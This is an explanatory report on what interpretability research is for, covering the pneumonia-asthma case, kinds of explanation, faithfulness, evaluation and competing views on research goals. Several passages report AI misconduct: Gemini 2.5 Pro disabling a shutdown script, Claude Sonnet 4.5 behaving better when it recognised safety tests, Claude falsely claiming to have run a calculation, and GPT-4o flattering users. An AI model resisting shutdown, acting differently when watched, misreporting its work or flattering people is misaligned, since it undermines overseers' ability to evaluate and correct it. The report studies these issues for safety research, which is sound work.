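# What interpretability research is for: explanations that help people use machine learning

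## What interpretability is and how explanations are made and tested

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a model produces its outputs. In this report, the term includes what some researchers call explainable AI. In this field, an explanation is any information about a model's workings or reasons that a person receives in addition to the model's output, such as a highlighted picture or a list of similar cases. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a system "in understandable terms to a human". This definition does not specify who the person is or what the explanation is for.

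In an often-retold example from the mid-1990s, a team in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. The team built eight kinds of model from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352, of whom about 11% had died (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). One method produced if-then rules that a person can read. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

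The rule that asthma lowered pneumonia patients' risk reflected a real pattern in the data, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for these patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the project's doctors worked out this cause when the modellers asked them about the rule, and thought that asthmatics probably also seek help sooner. This was informed judgement, since the data described patients on admission and left out their later treatment. If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

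The team already knew of the general danger. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the records covered only hospitalised patients, so any model built from them assumed that patients at low risk in hospital would stay at low risk at home. The readable rule identified a group for whom this assumption fails. The team decided against using its neural network, although Caruana and colleagues report that it was the most accurate model. The team could have dealt with the asthma problem by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but it could not find out which other patterns of the same kind the network had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the same records and found two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s: chronic lung disease and a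 history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, probably for similar reasons.

### What is inside a trained model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the automatic adjustment of those numbers until the outputs fit known outcomes in a set of examples. The inputs are called features: here a patient's age, blood pressure, asthma and so on. (Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also use "feature" for a pattern that a network represents internally.)

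A neural network does its calculation in layers. Cooper and colleagues' network had 63 inputs, a middle layer of eight units, and one output. Each middle unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a smooth curve *s*:

*h* = *s*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₃*x*₆₃)

The *x*'s are the patient's features, the *w*'s are the weights, and *h* is the unit's internal activation for that patient. The output unit combines the eight activations into an estimated probability of death. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ from patient to patient.

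Anyone could have printed the network's weights, about 600 of them, on a few sheets of paper, but no single weight is "the effect of asthma". Each of the eight middle units combines asthma with 62 other inputs, and because *s* is not a straight line, asthma's effect depends on the patient's other inputs. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives asthma one weight of its own. In the pneumonia project that weight also had the wrong sign, but Caruana and colleagues point out that a person could correct it by hand.

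Current systems have the same problem at a much larger scale. Their weights number in the billions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others and that most neurons seem to do many different jobs. Developers have no blueprint to consult either, because they design the training process and the capabilities emerge from it, as *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) explains. They can look up any activation but may not know what it is for.

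### What people want explained, and the kinds of explanation

Suppose the pneumonia model were in use. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic patient would want to know within a minute or two why the patient's score is so low, in enough detail to notice that the score holds only if the patient gets hospital care. A developer would want to find and be able to remove every pattern like the asthma one, across all patients, before the model goes into service. A scientist might have only a passing interest in the model, but the pattern suggests that early, aggressive treatment saves lives, and a study with treatment data could test that. Whether the pattern is an error also depends on the user. As Caruana notes, an insurer forecasting deaths among patients who get the usual care would be right to let asthma lower the estimate. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* sorts such aims into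 improving a model, justifying it and discovering things with it, and researchers disagree about which of them the field should serve.

One kind of explanation, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output. For a photograph, a common method calculates how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score for a label such as "Siberian husky", and highlights the most sensitive regions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that such a map holds only for that exact image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

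Other explanations use examples. A system that classifies a tumour as malignant can show the past tumours that most resemble it, meaning those that produce the most similar activations inside the network. An explanation can also show how a different input would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that the loan would have been approved if they had $1,000 less debt.

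Concept-based explanations use properties that people already have a word for. Vaughan and Wallach's *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* describes one technique that takes example pictures of a concept such as "striped" from the user and estimates how sensitive a prediction is to that concept.

Finally, some researchers try to trace a model's internal mechanism. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal features for "Texas" and for naming a capital, which together led to "Austin". They tested this account by replacing the Texas features with those for California. In a similar test, they replaced the values representing "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model then completed "the opposite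 of small is" with "little". Such interventions are much better evidence than a plausible diagram, because they test whether altering the proposed mechanism has the expected effect.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Lipton distinguishes two things people mean when they call a model interpretable. One is transparency, where a person can follow how the model works. The other is post-hoc explanation, such as a saliency map, which extracts useful information from a trained model, though it may do so without making clear how the model works.

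Transparency comes in degrees. A person might be able to hold the whole model in mind, or only to understand each part separately. Lipton argues that rules, decision trees and linear models are not inherently readable, since any of them can grow too large. The rule-based models in the pneumonia project, for example, contained between 90 and 427 rules, far more than a doctor could keep in mind, but reading the rules one at a time was enough to catch the asthma problem.

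Caruana and colleagues' later model was designed for this kind of reading. It adds up separate contributions:

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *f*(age, cancer) + …

Each *f* is a graph, for one feature or a pair of features, that an expert can inspect. The pneumonia model has 56 of these graphs, and an expert who distrusts the one for asthma can flatten it or redraw it. Being readable did not make the model less accurate. It scored 0.857 on a standard measure, the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, compared with 0.846 for random forests (a less readable method) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

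Results like this support Rudin (2018), whose *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is the best-known attack on post-hoc explanation. A common way to explain a model is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong in some cases, because if it were perfect, nobody would need the original. A user who knows that it is wrong in a tenth of cases does not know which tenth. Other post-hoc explanations give too little information to explain much. Rudin shows saliency maps of one photograph for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin therefore recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions, and considers a rule against selling black boxes where an equally accurate readable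 model exists.

The argument from imperfect imitation applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as that a certain score rises when stripes are present, can be accurate while leaving most of the model out. The case for readable models also rests on evidence that they can predict about as well as others, and this evidence looks strong for tables of meaningful variables. Rudin cites a list of three rules, using only age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs. In the pneumonia project, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Pictures and text are harder, because a pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin thinks some readability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy. For language models, *Weight-sparse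 transformers* reports small, understandable circuits for simple behaviours but acknowledges that the most powerful models are still a long way off. People who need explanations of such models will mostly have to rely on explanations produced after training.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, whether or not anyone finds it useful. An explanation can match the model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a second model built to imitate the first could use race and reproduce most of its predictions. The resulting explanation, "because this person is black", would describe a calculation the first model never made. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model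 that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

Explanations in fluent prose carry the same risk. Anthropic researcher Josh Batson described a case in which Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the company's tools found "no evidence at all of this having occurred" (Fortune, 2025). The tools may have missed something, but the model's own account clearly doesn't prove what happened inside it.

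A faithful explanation is not always useful. A printout of the pneumonia network's 600 weights would be perfectly faithful but would not help a doctor. An explanation can also be useful when it is not known to be faithful, as the asthma rule was. The rule explained the rule-based model, but the team treated it as evidence about the neural network, reasoning that if one method had learned the pattern from these data, the other must have too. Nobody verified this, and the rules were probably an incomplete account of the network, since Caruana believes that it had also learned the chest-pain pattern. The asthma rule still helped keep a risky model away from patients. How much faithfulness someone needs seems to depend on the job. Repairing a model requires knowing what it computes, whereas a doctor who looks through similar past cases may reach a better decision even if the network never compared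 any cases.

### Three levels of testing

Researchers need experiments to find out whether an explanation works. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers too often settled for "you'll know it when you see it", and they distinguished three levels of evaluation.

The most demanding kind of test has real users do real tasks. Cooper and colleagues sketched such a trial for the pneumonia model, in which randomly chosen clinicians would get the tool and researchers would check whether their patients do as well as other patients while more of them stay at home. Testing an explanation would also require a group of clinicians who see only the risk score, to separate the explanation's effect from the score's. Trials like this take careful design and a lot of experts' time, and the result is about one task, but they measure what people care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing how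 much the explanation helps with how much one written by a human does.

A cheaper level of evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, say what would have to change in an input to change the output, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. Researchers can recruit many people this way and control conditions such as time pressure. They learn whether people understand an explanation, but have to argue separately that this understanding would help a doctor.

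Automatic measures need no participants. For example, a researcher might count the rules in a model and treat fewer as better. This takes few resources and anyone can repeat it, which suits methods that are still immature. But the count is useful only to the extent that earlier studies with people have shown it tracks something that benefits them. Checks of faithfulness, such as the Texas replacement, can also be done without users, and they don't show whether anyone is better off either.

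An experiment that Vaughan and Wallach describe shows that an explanation can do well at one level and badly at another. They and their collaborators asked online workers to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants were shown the model's real weights, which is about as faithful as an explanation can be. The two-feature model with visible weights did best by a simple count of features and by a prediction test, since participants who saw it were best at guessing the model's output. But on typical apartments people followed the model's advice about equally in every condition, and seeing the weights made them worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, probably because they had too much to take in.

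## Competing answers to what interpretability research is for

The visible weights in Vaughan and Wallach's experiment were more useful for predicting what the model would do than for catching its mistakes. Researchers have never agreed on which of these purposes should come first, and several prominent researchers argued about it publicly in 2025.

### Bau's three views

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) divides the research of Bau's laboratory by motive. On the adversarial view, a model may output one thing while representing another internally, and the researcher's job is to detect when this happens, which Bau compares to building a lie detector. On the empowerment view, the danger is that people will stop knowing and understanding things once machines do most of the thinking, and the researcher's job is to increase human insight. This could include teaching people things that only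 a model has learned, as one group did with chess grandmasters. On the scientific view, neural networks deserve study because they are a second example of intelligence that researchers can take apart.

Bau calls empowerment the most important of these and thinks researchers do too little of it, but he spent the talk defending science. A workshop had asked him to respond to a call from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for more practical research, and he answered with the history of Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles, a useful product. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could show distant ships hours before the naked eye could see them. Galileo then turned it from ships to the sky and found the moons of Jupiter.

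A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been wrestling with the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph. The story still supports curiosity about important questions, but one famous success can't show how often such curiosity leads to discoveries, because we don't hear about the people who found nothing interesting.

### The safety case

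*The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes the best-known case for the adversarial purpose. Because nobody designs a language model's behaviour directly, its developers can't predict everything it will do. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Behavioural tests are a weak safeguard against deception in particular, because a deceptive model would try to pass them. Amodei compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Because models are opaque, nobody can catch one thinking deceitfully, so the evidence for these risks consists mainly of theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable.

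Amodei therefore wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would be highly likely to find a tendency to lie, a flaw in the model's safeguards or many other problems. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problem and scan it again. He expected this to be possible within five to ten years, but thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices and to restrict chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability more time.

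The scan was still far from working. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its medium-sized models, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the inventory covered at most about 3% of the model. Researchers can find problems with a partial inventory, but they can't use it to show that a model has none, which is what someone deciding whether to release a powerful model would most like to know. Amodei argues that every advance still makes problems easier to diagnose, though he admits that there is a gap between having a catalogue of concepts and using it to reduce any risk.

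Some philosophers also want to understand the whole system. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that explaining a model piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that society needs this overall understanding for safety.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a model's internal mechanisms. The most ambitious version is to reverse-engineer the model completely, which the Google DeepMind team that Nanda leads used to pursue. Like Amodei, the team ultimately wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to go well. But in December 2025 it announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, and Nanda explained why in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

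One reason was something that had happened at Anthropic. The company's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour at all, and the explanation turned out to be that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers dealt with this by comparing the model's internal activations *a* on two kinds of prompt:

*v* = *a*("you're in a test") − *a*("you are talking to a real user")

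They then subtracted *v* from the model's activations and ran the safety tests again. This time the model behaved less as if it were in a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour was roughly 8%. The subtraction itself might have caused some of that behaviour, because *v* might also contain something related to misbehaviour. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers have to check for it. None of this required anything close to a full account of the model. Nanda says, in stronger language, that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless here.

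The other reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, of which few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations as a sum:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction the tool has learned for one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature for the current input. Nearly all the *f*'s are zero. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone of voice. In the first half of 2024 the team tried to make the approximation closer without making more features active. The numbers improved, but Nanda does not think the team learned much. The approximation was never perfect, and nobody knew how close it had to be to be useful.

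The team learned more once it asked what people could do with the tool. Sparse autoencoders did well when researchers had no idea what was happening inside a model and wanted hypotheses, including ones they would not have thought of, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. These simpler tools include steering vectors, such as *v* above, and linear probes, which are basic classifiers trained on activations with known labels. Researchers can use this fairly specific result to decide when to use a sparse autoencoder, which eighteen more months of better approximations might not have helped them do.

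From this the team drew the general rule that researchers should test their work on a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a distant goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from noticing that they are being tested, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from noticing. The team considers a proxy good if success at it would change researchers' minds about how close they are to the goal.

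The rule also favours simple methods. Nanda's team investigated why the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looks like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused, because it could not both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

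### Whether proxy tasks lose sight of the goal

Researchers may get good at the proxy and forget what it was for. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models whose reasoning contains an open admission, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test set full of such admissions but would miss a model that lies without admitting it. The team proposes that researchers keep looking for ways they could do well on a proxy without getting closer to the goal.

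This advice is sensible but hard to follow in the cases that matter most. Vaughan and Wallach could discover that predicting a model's output is a poor proxy for noticing its mistakes because they measured both with the same participants. Researchers can't make that comparison when the goal concerns future models. They can vary the proxy, try it on several current models and ask critics to look for ways it fails, but they may not learn that it has failed until a more capable model arrives.

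Researchers can hardly give up proxies, though. The closeness of a sparse autoencoder's approximation was also a proxy, and a worse one, because no one could connect it to anything they wanted. Researchers who trust their own sense of having understood something are relying on a proxy too, one they can't easily check. The worry about losing sight of the goal therefore seems to be a reason to use several different proxies and not to optimise any of them for very long.

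### Research that leads to action

Nanda's team judges its work by one goal. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a broader standard that counts better performance, fairer decisions and more useful explanations as well as safety. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action, in their sense, is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. The asthma rule meets this definition easily, provided that the Pittsburgh team would have used its neural network if nobody had read the rule.

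Orgad and colleagues treat actionability as a matter of degree and measure it on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a work specifies the action. "This could inform safety research" is at the bottom, and an exact procedure with code is at the top. Validation is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. A study that describes part of a network as a kind of memory may be low on both scales, but other researchers have built on such a study to develop methods for editing the facts a model has stored. Those methods are high on both because they come with instructions and measured effects. Untested proposals for cheaper training are concrete but not validated.

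Orgad and colleagues mostly blame incentives for how little of the field is in the top corner. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without asking for a use, and reviewers may dismiss a working application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. Many studies also use tiny models and artificial tasks, or compare an interpretability method only with other interpretability methods. In one benchmark that included ordinary alternatives, prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

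The paper names five areas in which knowing why a model does something should give people an advantage:

- failures that persist as models get larger, such as invented facts
- alignment, where developers need to know what a model is aiming at
- targeted repairs that avoid retraining the whole model
- the design of new architectures
- the translation of internal signals into concepts that a professional can use, so that a radiologist learns which clinical signs mattered instead of which pixels

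The argument is strongest for repairs, where methods exist, although the authors say these are not yet fully practical. For alignment, it relies more on reasoning. Orgad and colleagues hold that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability. That may be right, but it doesn't show that interpretability can establish them.

Orgad and colleagues turn their argument into a checklist for researchers, who should choose a specific problem, decide who will act on the findings, and state what those people should do. If possible, researchers should then carry out the action themselves in a realistic setting and compare it with the standard alternatives. The results should hold on other models, leave unrelated abilities intact and be useful to the intended audience, which might be developers, clinicians or regulators. For explanations given to users, the most direct measure is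 whether people do their task better, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies do not show this reliably. Most of their own success stories are about changing models. The paper has much less evidence that explanations improved people's decisions, even though they say they want to centre the field on human users.

### Judging curiosity by its later uses

Orgad and colleagues allow for exploratory work because others may build on it later. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether others have built on interpretability research in language technology. They collected all the papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with everything that those papers cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384 publications. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

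The results partly support both sides. Most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield. Semantic Scholar, the database that supplied the citations, labels some of them as highly influential. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers on other topics that had a highly influential citation to one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability never leads to improvements. On the other hand, researchers cite the influential interpretability papers mostly as background. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, 28 had no highly influential citation to any interpretability work. Survey respondents thought that recent progress would have been slower without interpretability but not impossible, and those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower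 than outsiders did.

Orgad and colleagues, two of whom worked on the citation study, take it to show that interpretability research mainly influences how researchers think. This seems a fair reading, but the study counts any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of language models or their behaviour, so its results may be weak evidence about the reverse-engineering that Nanda's team abandoned. Citations also track what researchers use, and a method could be cited thousands of times without helping a doctor or a loan applicant.

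The favourite example of curiosity-driven research proving useful is the discovery of the induction head, a mechanism inside language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. This helps a model pick up patterns from its prompt. Orgad and colleagues write that the discovery directly influenced Mamba, which belongs to a different family of architectures called state-space models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also credits the discovery with better state-space models, but names H3 and BASED rather than Mamba. Neither offers evidence of what the designers would have done without the discovery, although Orgad and colleagues' own definition of an action requires it. The discovery plausibly influenced state-space models, but the claim that it directly influenced Mamba needs more support than Orgad and colleagues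 give.

Even a well-documented success would settle the matter only afterwards, too late to help someone choosing a project today. Nanda's team handles this by limiting the time spent on open exploration. Researchers pick a promising setting, explore freely for about two weeks, and then look for an objective task that confirms they have found something. Testing a prediction that could have turned out false is enough, so much basic science would qualify. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity without such limits, but thinks too many already do. Bau would presumably prefer a different balance. Neither side has much evidence about what the right balance is, since nobody has counted the explorations that led nowhere.

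### Sceptics and a reply

Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that opacity is the real problem, because people who demand interpretable models usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that the model does not discriminate. Interpretability is one possible means to these ends, and researchers who treat it as the goal overlook other solutions. For example, a bank can look for discrimination by comparing its model's decisions on similar applicants from different groups, without knowing how the model works.

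This is a good reason to state the goal first, and it agrees with much of what Nanda and Orgad recommend, but it is a less convincing reason to do without interpretability. Checking outputs works when people know what to check for, and in the pneumonia project nobody thought to ask about asthma until somebody read the rule.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize mechanistic interpretability in particular. They argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so big. Any explanation short enough to read must therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous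 ones.

They also list disappointing results. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values, so the maps can't have shown what the network had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind group spent months locating the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for a single task, but they worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

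The argument from length is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete explanation that one person can grasp. It has less force against short answers to particular questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The authors favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control models. Subtracting *v* from Claude's activations was this kind of work, so they are closer to Nanda on what to do next than their title suggests. They and Nanda differ more on whether ambitious projects deserve continued funding.

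Potts replied to sceptics a few months later. He argues that neural networks are not beyond understanding, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He compares people who think engineering can do without theory to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind. He answers the complaint that interpretability never improves anything by listing improvements going back to 2013, when two researchers used a new way of explaining an image classifier to build a better one.

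The list is useful, but part of the defence depends on a very wide definition of interpretability. Potts argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks behave, and counts even informal, improvised analysis as interpretability. Interpretability is almost bound to be useful under that definition, but this doesn't answer the sceptics' question about its more specialised methods.

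Potts concedes that the case is weaker on safety, writing in August 2025 that he still had no success story for interpretability there. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, flattering users and agreeing with them, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of its internal mechanisms. If his own livelihood depended on a model's safety, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. The work on Sonnet 4.5, which came soon afterwards, is arguably an early case of this. The behavioural tests had stopped working, and a simple intervention on the model's internals helped to restore them.

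### Understanding enough to use a model

Much of this debate is about developers, but Been Kim, a Google researcher who co-wrote the definition of interpretability with Doshi-Velez, has spent more of her career on the people who use models. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), she separates interpretability for science from interpretability for responsible use. She was mainly interested in the second at the time, which requires people to understand "just enough to safely use the tool". You can cut down a tree with a chainsaw without knowing how its engine works, if you have read the warnings in the manual. Similarly, a doctor may need to know only that a cancer model relies on signs that doctors recognise and ignores a meaningless blue tint in the images.

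Kim wants explanations to reveal when a system is unsafe, not to make people trust it. She points out in Quanta Magazine that people are gullible and their trust is easy to win. Another practical reason for her approach was that companies were already using many models that nobody had designed for interpretability, and were unlikely to replace them all. A year later, in *Ask a Techspert* (Åkerman, 2020), she returned to the example of the saw and added a more ambitious hope that machine learning could show scientists things they had not known.

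The comparison with a chainsaw has a weakness. A chainsaw's manufacturer can write the manual because it knows how the machine works and how people get hurt, but nobody has that knowledge of a large neural network. Before users can get by with just enough understanding, someone else has to discover the hazards, which may take much more understanding than users need. The modest aim for users therefore seems to depend on the more demanding work that Amodei and Nanda want, or at least on thorough testing.

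Kim came to put more weight on science. In *Been Kim*, a column for DeepLearning.AI, she describes explanation tools that produced the same results for an untrained model as for a trained one, and notes that even good explanations do not necessarily improve how people use a model. She concludes that researchers need to re-examine how they build these tools. In her 2022 keynote, summarised in TWIML AI's *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022), she called for studying AI systems as scientific objects, both alone and together with people.

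By 2025 Kim was defending understanding as valuable in itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should explain themselves in conversation, adapting to what each user knows. They write that most interpretability treats explanations as a means to something else, such as debugging, whereas their approach "inherently values" improving human understanding. Several people in the survey by Mosbach and colleagues felt the same way about research, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

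Two claims about the value of understanding models need different support. The first is that understanding is good even if nobody ever uses it, as many people think about astronomy. An argument about usefulness can't refute this claim, but the claim doesn't help a hospital choose which explanation to buy. The second, which Kim and colleagues rely on heavily, is that people should keep up with increasingly capable models so that they are not helpless later. This makes understanding a means to ends that nobody can yet specify. On either claim, researchers still have to test whether people have understood anything, because someone who feels enlightened by a fluent explanation may be unable to predict what the model will do next.

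### Where the purposes conflict

A single method can sometimes serve several purposes, as the readable pneumonia model did, but some conflicts between purposes are hard to avoid. The clearest is between completeness and brevity. A safety auditor wants to rule out dangerous behaviour, which could be in any part of the model that an explanation omits. A doctor or a loan applicant has a few minutes to make one decision, and every extra detail makes it harder to notice the one that matters.

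Anthropic's Josh Batson told Lawfare that people want explanations that make sense to them, whereas interpretability researchers give priority to getting the mechanism right. By contrast, Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* argues that explainable AI is broadly right to put what people can understand ahead of completeness, and sometimes even ahead of realism. This is reasonable for a user whose decision depends on one or two facts, but an auditor who accepted it could miss what the audit was meant to find.

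The purposes also call for different assumptions about the model. Kim and colleagues need a cooperative model because it does the explaining, and they say their approach is less suitable for high-stakes cases in which a model might deceive. The auditor has to assume that the model might deceive. The purposes also differ on what counts as success. If the discovery of induction heads did lead to better architectures, Orgad and colleagues can count that as a benefit. For someone who thinks, like Amodei, that interpretability is in a race with increasingly capable models, the same discovery may have been a setback, because better architectures could make models more capable. Orgad and colleagues note that some researchers object to improving performance for this kind of reason.

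Dividing the work between experts and doctors can ease the conflict between completeness and brevity. An expert could check every graph in the later pneumonia model before it went into use, and a doctor with an asthmatic patient would then need only the asthma graph, or a one-line warning about it. But someone has to decide which graph or warning to show the doctor, and that requires knowing what the doctor is about to do.

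## Naming who needs an explanation and what they will do with it

If a manager tells a team to "make the loan model interpretable," the team can't finish the task until it finds out who will read the explanation, what that person wants to know, and what they could do differently once they know it.

A good first step is to collect people's questions. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), a survey of the field, describes interviews with 20 designers that produced more than 50 questions users commonly ask about 16 applications of machine learning. Some of the questions sound alike but need different answers. A rejected loan applicant who asks "why not?" wants to know how their case differs from one the bank would accept, while an applicant who asks "how could I get a yes?" wants a change they can make. Other questions have little to do with the model's reasoning. A loan officer who asks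 how often the model is wrong needs an error rate, which a saliency map doesn't provide.

### One loan model, six audiences

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. Orgad and colleagues match five audiences with typical actions and suitable kinds of explanation. The table below applies their scheme to the bank, using questions invented for this example, and adds the applicant, an audience they leave out.

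| Person | Question | Action the answer could change | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned a pattern that will fail in use? | Correct the training data or the model | The training examples behind a pattern, or a graph of each feature's effect |
| Deployment engineer | Why have refusals doubled since Monday? | Repair a data feed or restore the old model | A comparison of this week's inputs and errors with last week's |
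| Credit analyst (domain expert) | Does the model treat seasonal income sensibly? | Ask for a different feature, or approve the model | The effect of features the analyst already works with |
| Loan officer (end user) | Should I follow this refusal? | Accept it, override it or ask for documents | A few reasons in plain words |
| Applicant (person affected) | Is this right, and what can I do about it? | Correct the data, contest the decision or reapply | The data used, their effect, and changes the applicant could make |
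| Auditor or regulator | Does the bank treat some groups unfairly? | Order changes or allow continued use | A summary of the whole system, with access to individual cases |

The loan officer has a few minutes to consider a refusal and can override it, while the applicant has weeks to consider the same refusal but cannot. The regulator needs evidence about thousands of decisions, since the reasons for one refusal show very little about discrimination. Regulators also have to check a company's claims about its model, often with limited access to it, and a clearer summary won't solve that problem. Orgad and colleagues consider verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

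### What practitioners reported

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people at 20 companies, including banks, healthcare firms and social media companies. The researchers sorted the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Breakers are the domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for ways the model could go wrong. Consumers use the model's output. One person can have several of these roles.

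Much of the work the interviewees described happens before there is a model to explain. In banks, builders ask business analysts which features make sense for judging credit. Some also work with the auditors to write a document that explains each feature and why using it carries no legal risk. A data engineer at a large bank said this early cooperation makes the auditors easier to convince later. Once a model is running, its behaviour may puzzle people for reasons outside the model. One interviewee had struggled to tell whether a fault came from the model or from the software that feeds it data. An explanation of the model alone could lead a deployment engineer to look for the fault in the wrong place.

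Several interviewees wanted explanations that pointed to something they could change. A consultant found that the most influential features were usually banal, and that the fifth or sixth was more likely to be new and within the business's control. A data scientist in healthcare said that doctors would rather know which aspects of a patient they could alter than why the model made its prediction. At one bank, staff who dealt with customers wanted explanations that would help them turn refusals into approvals. A team has to decide whose success counts, because an explanation that helps an employee get a risky loan approved may lose the bank money.

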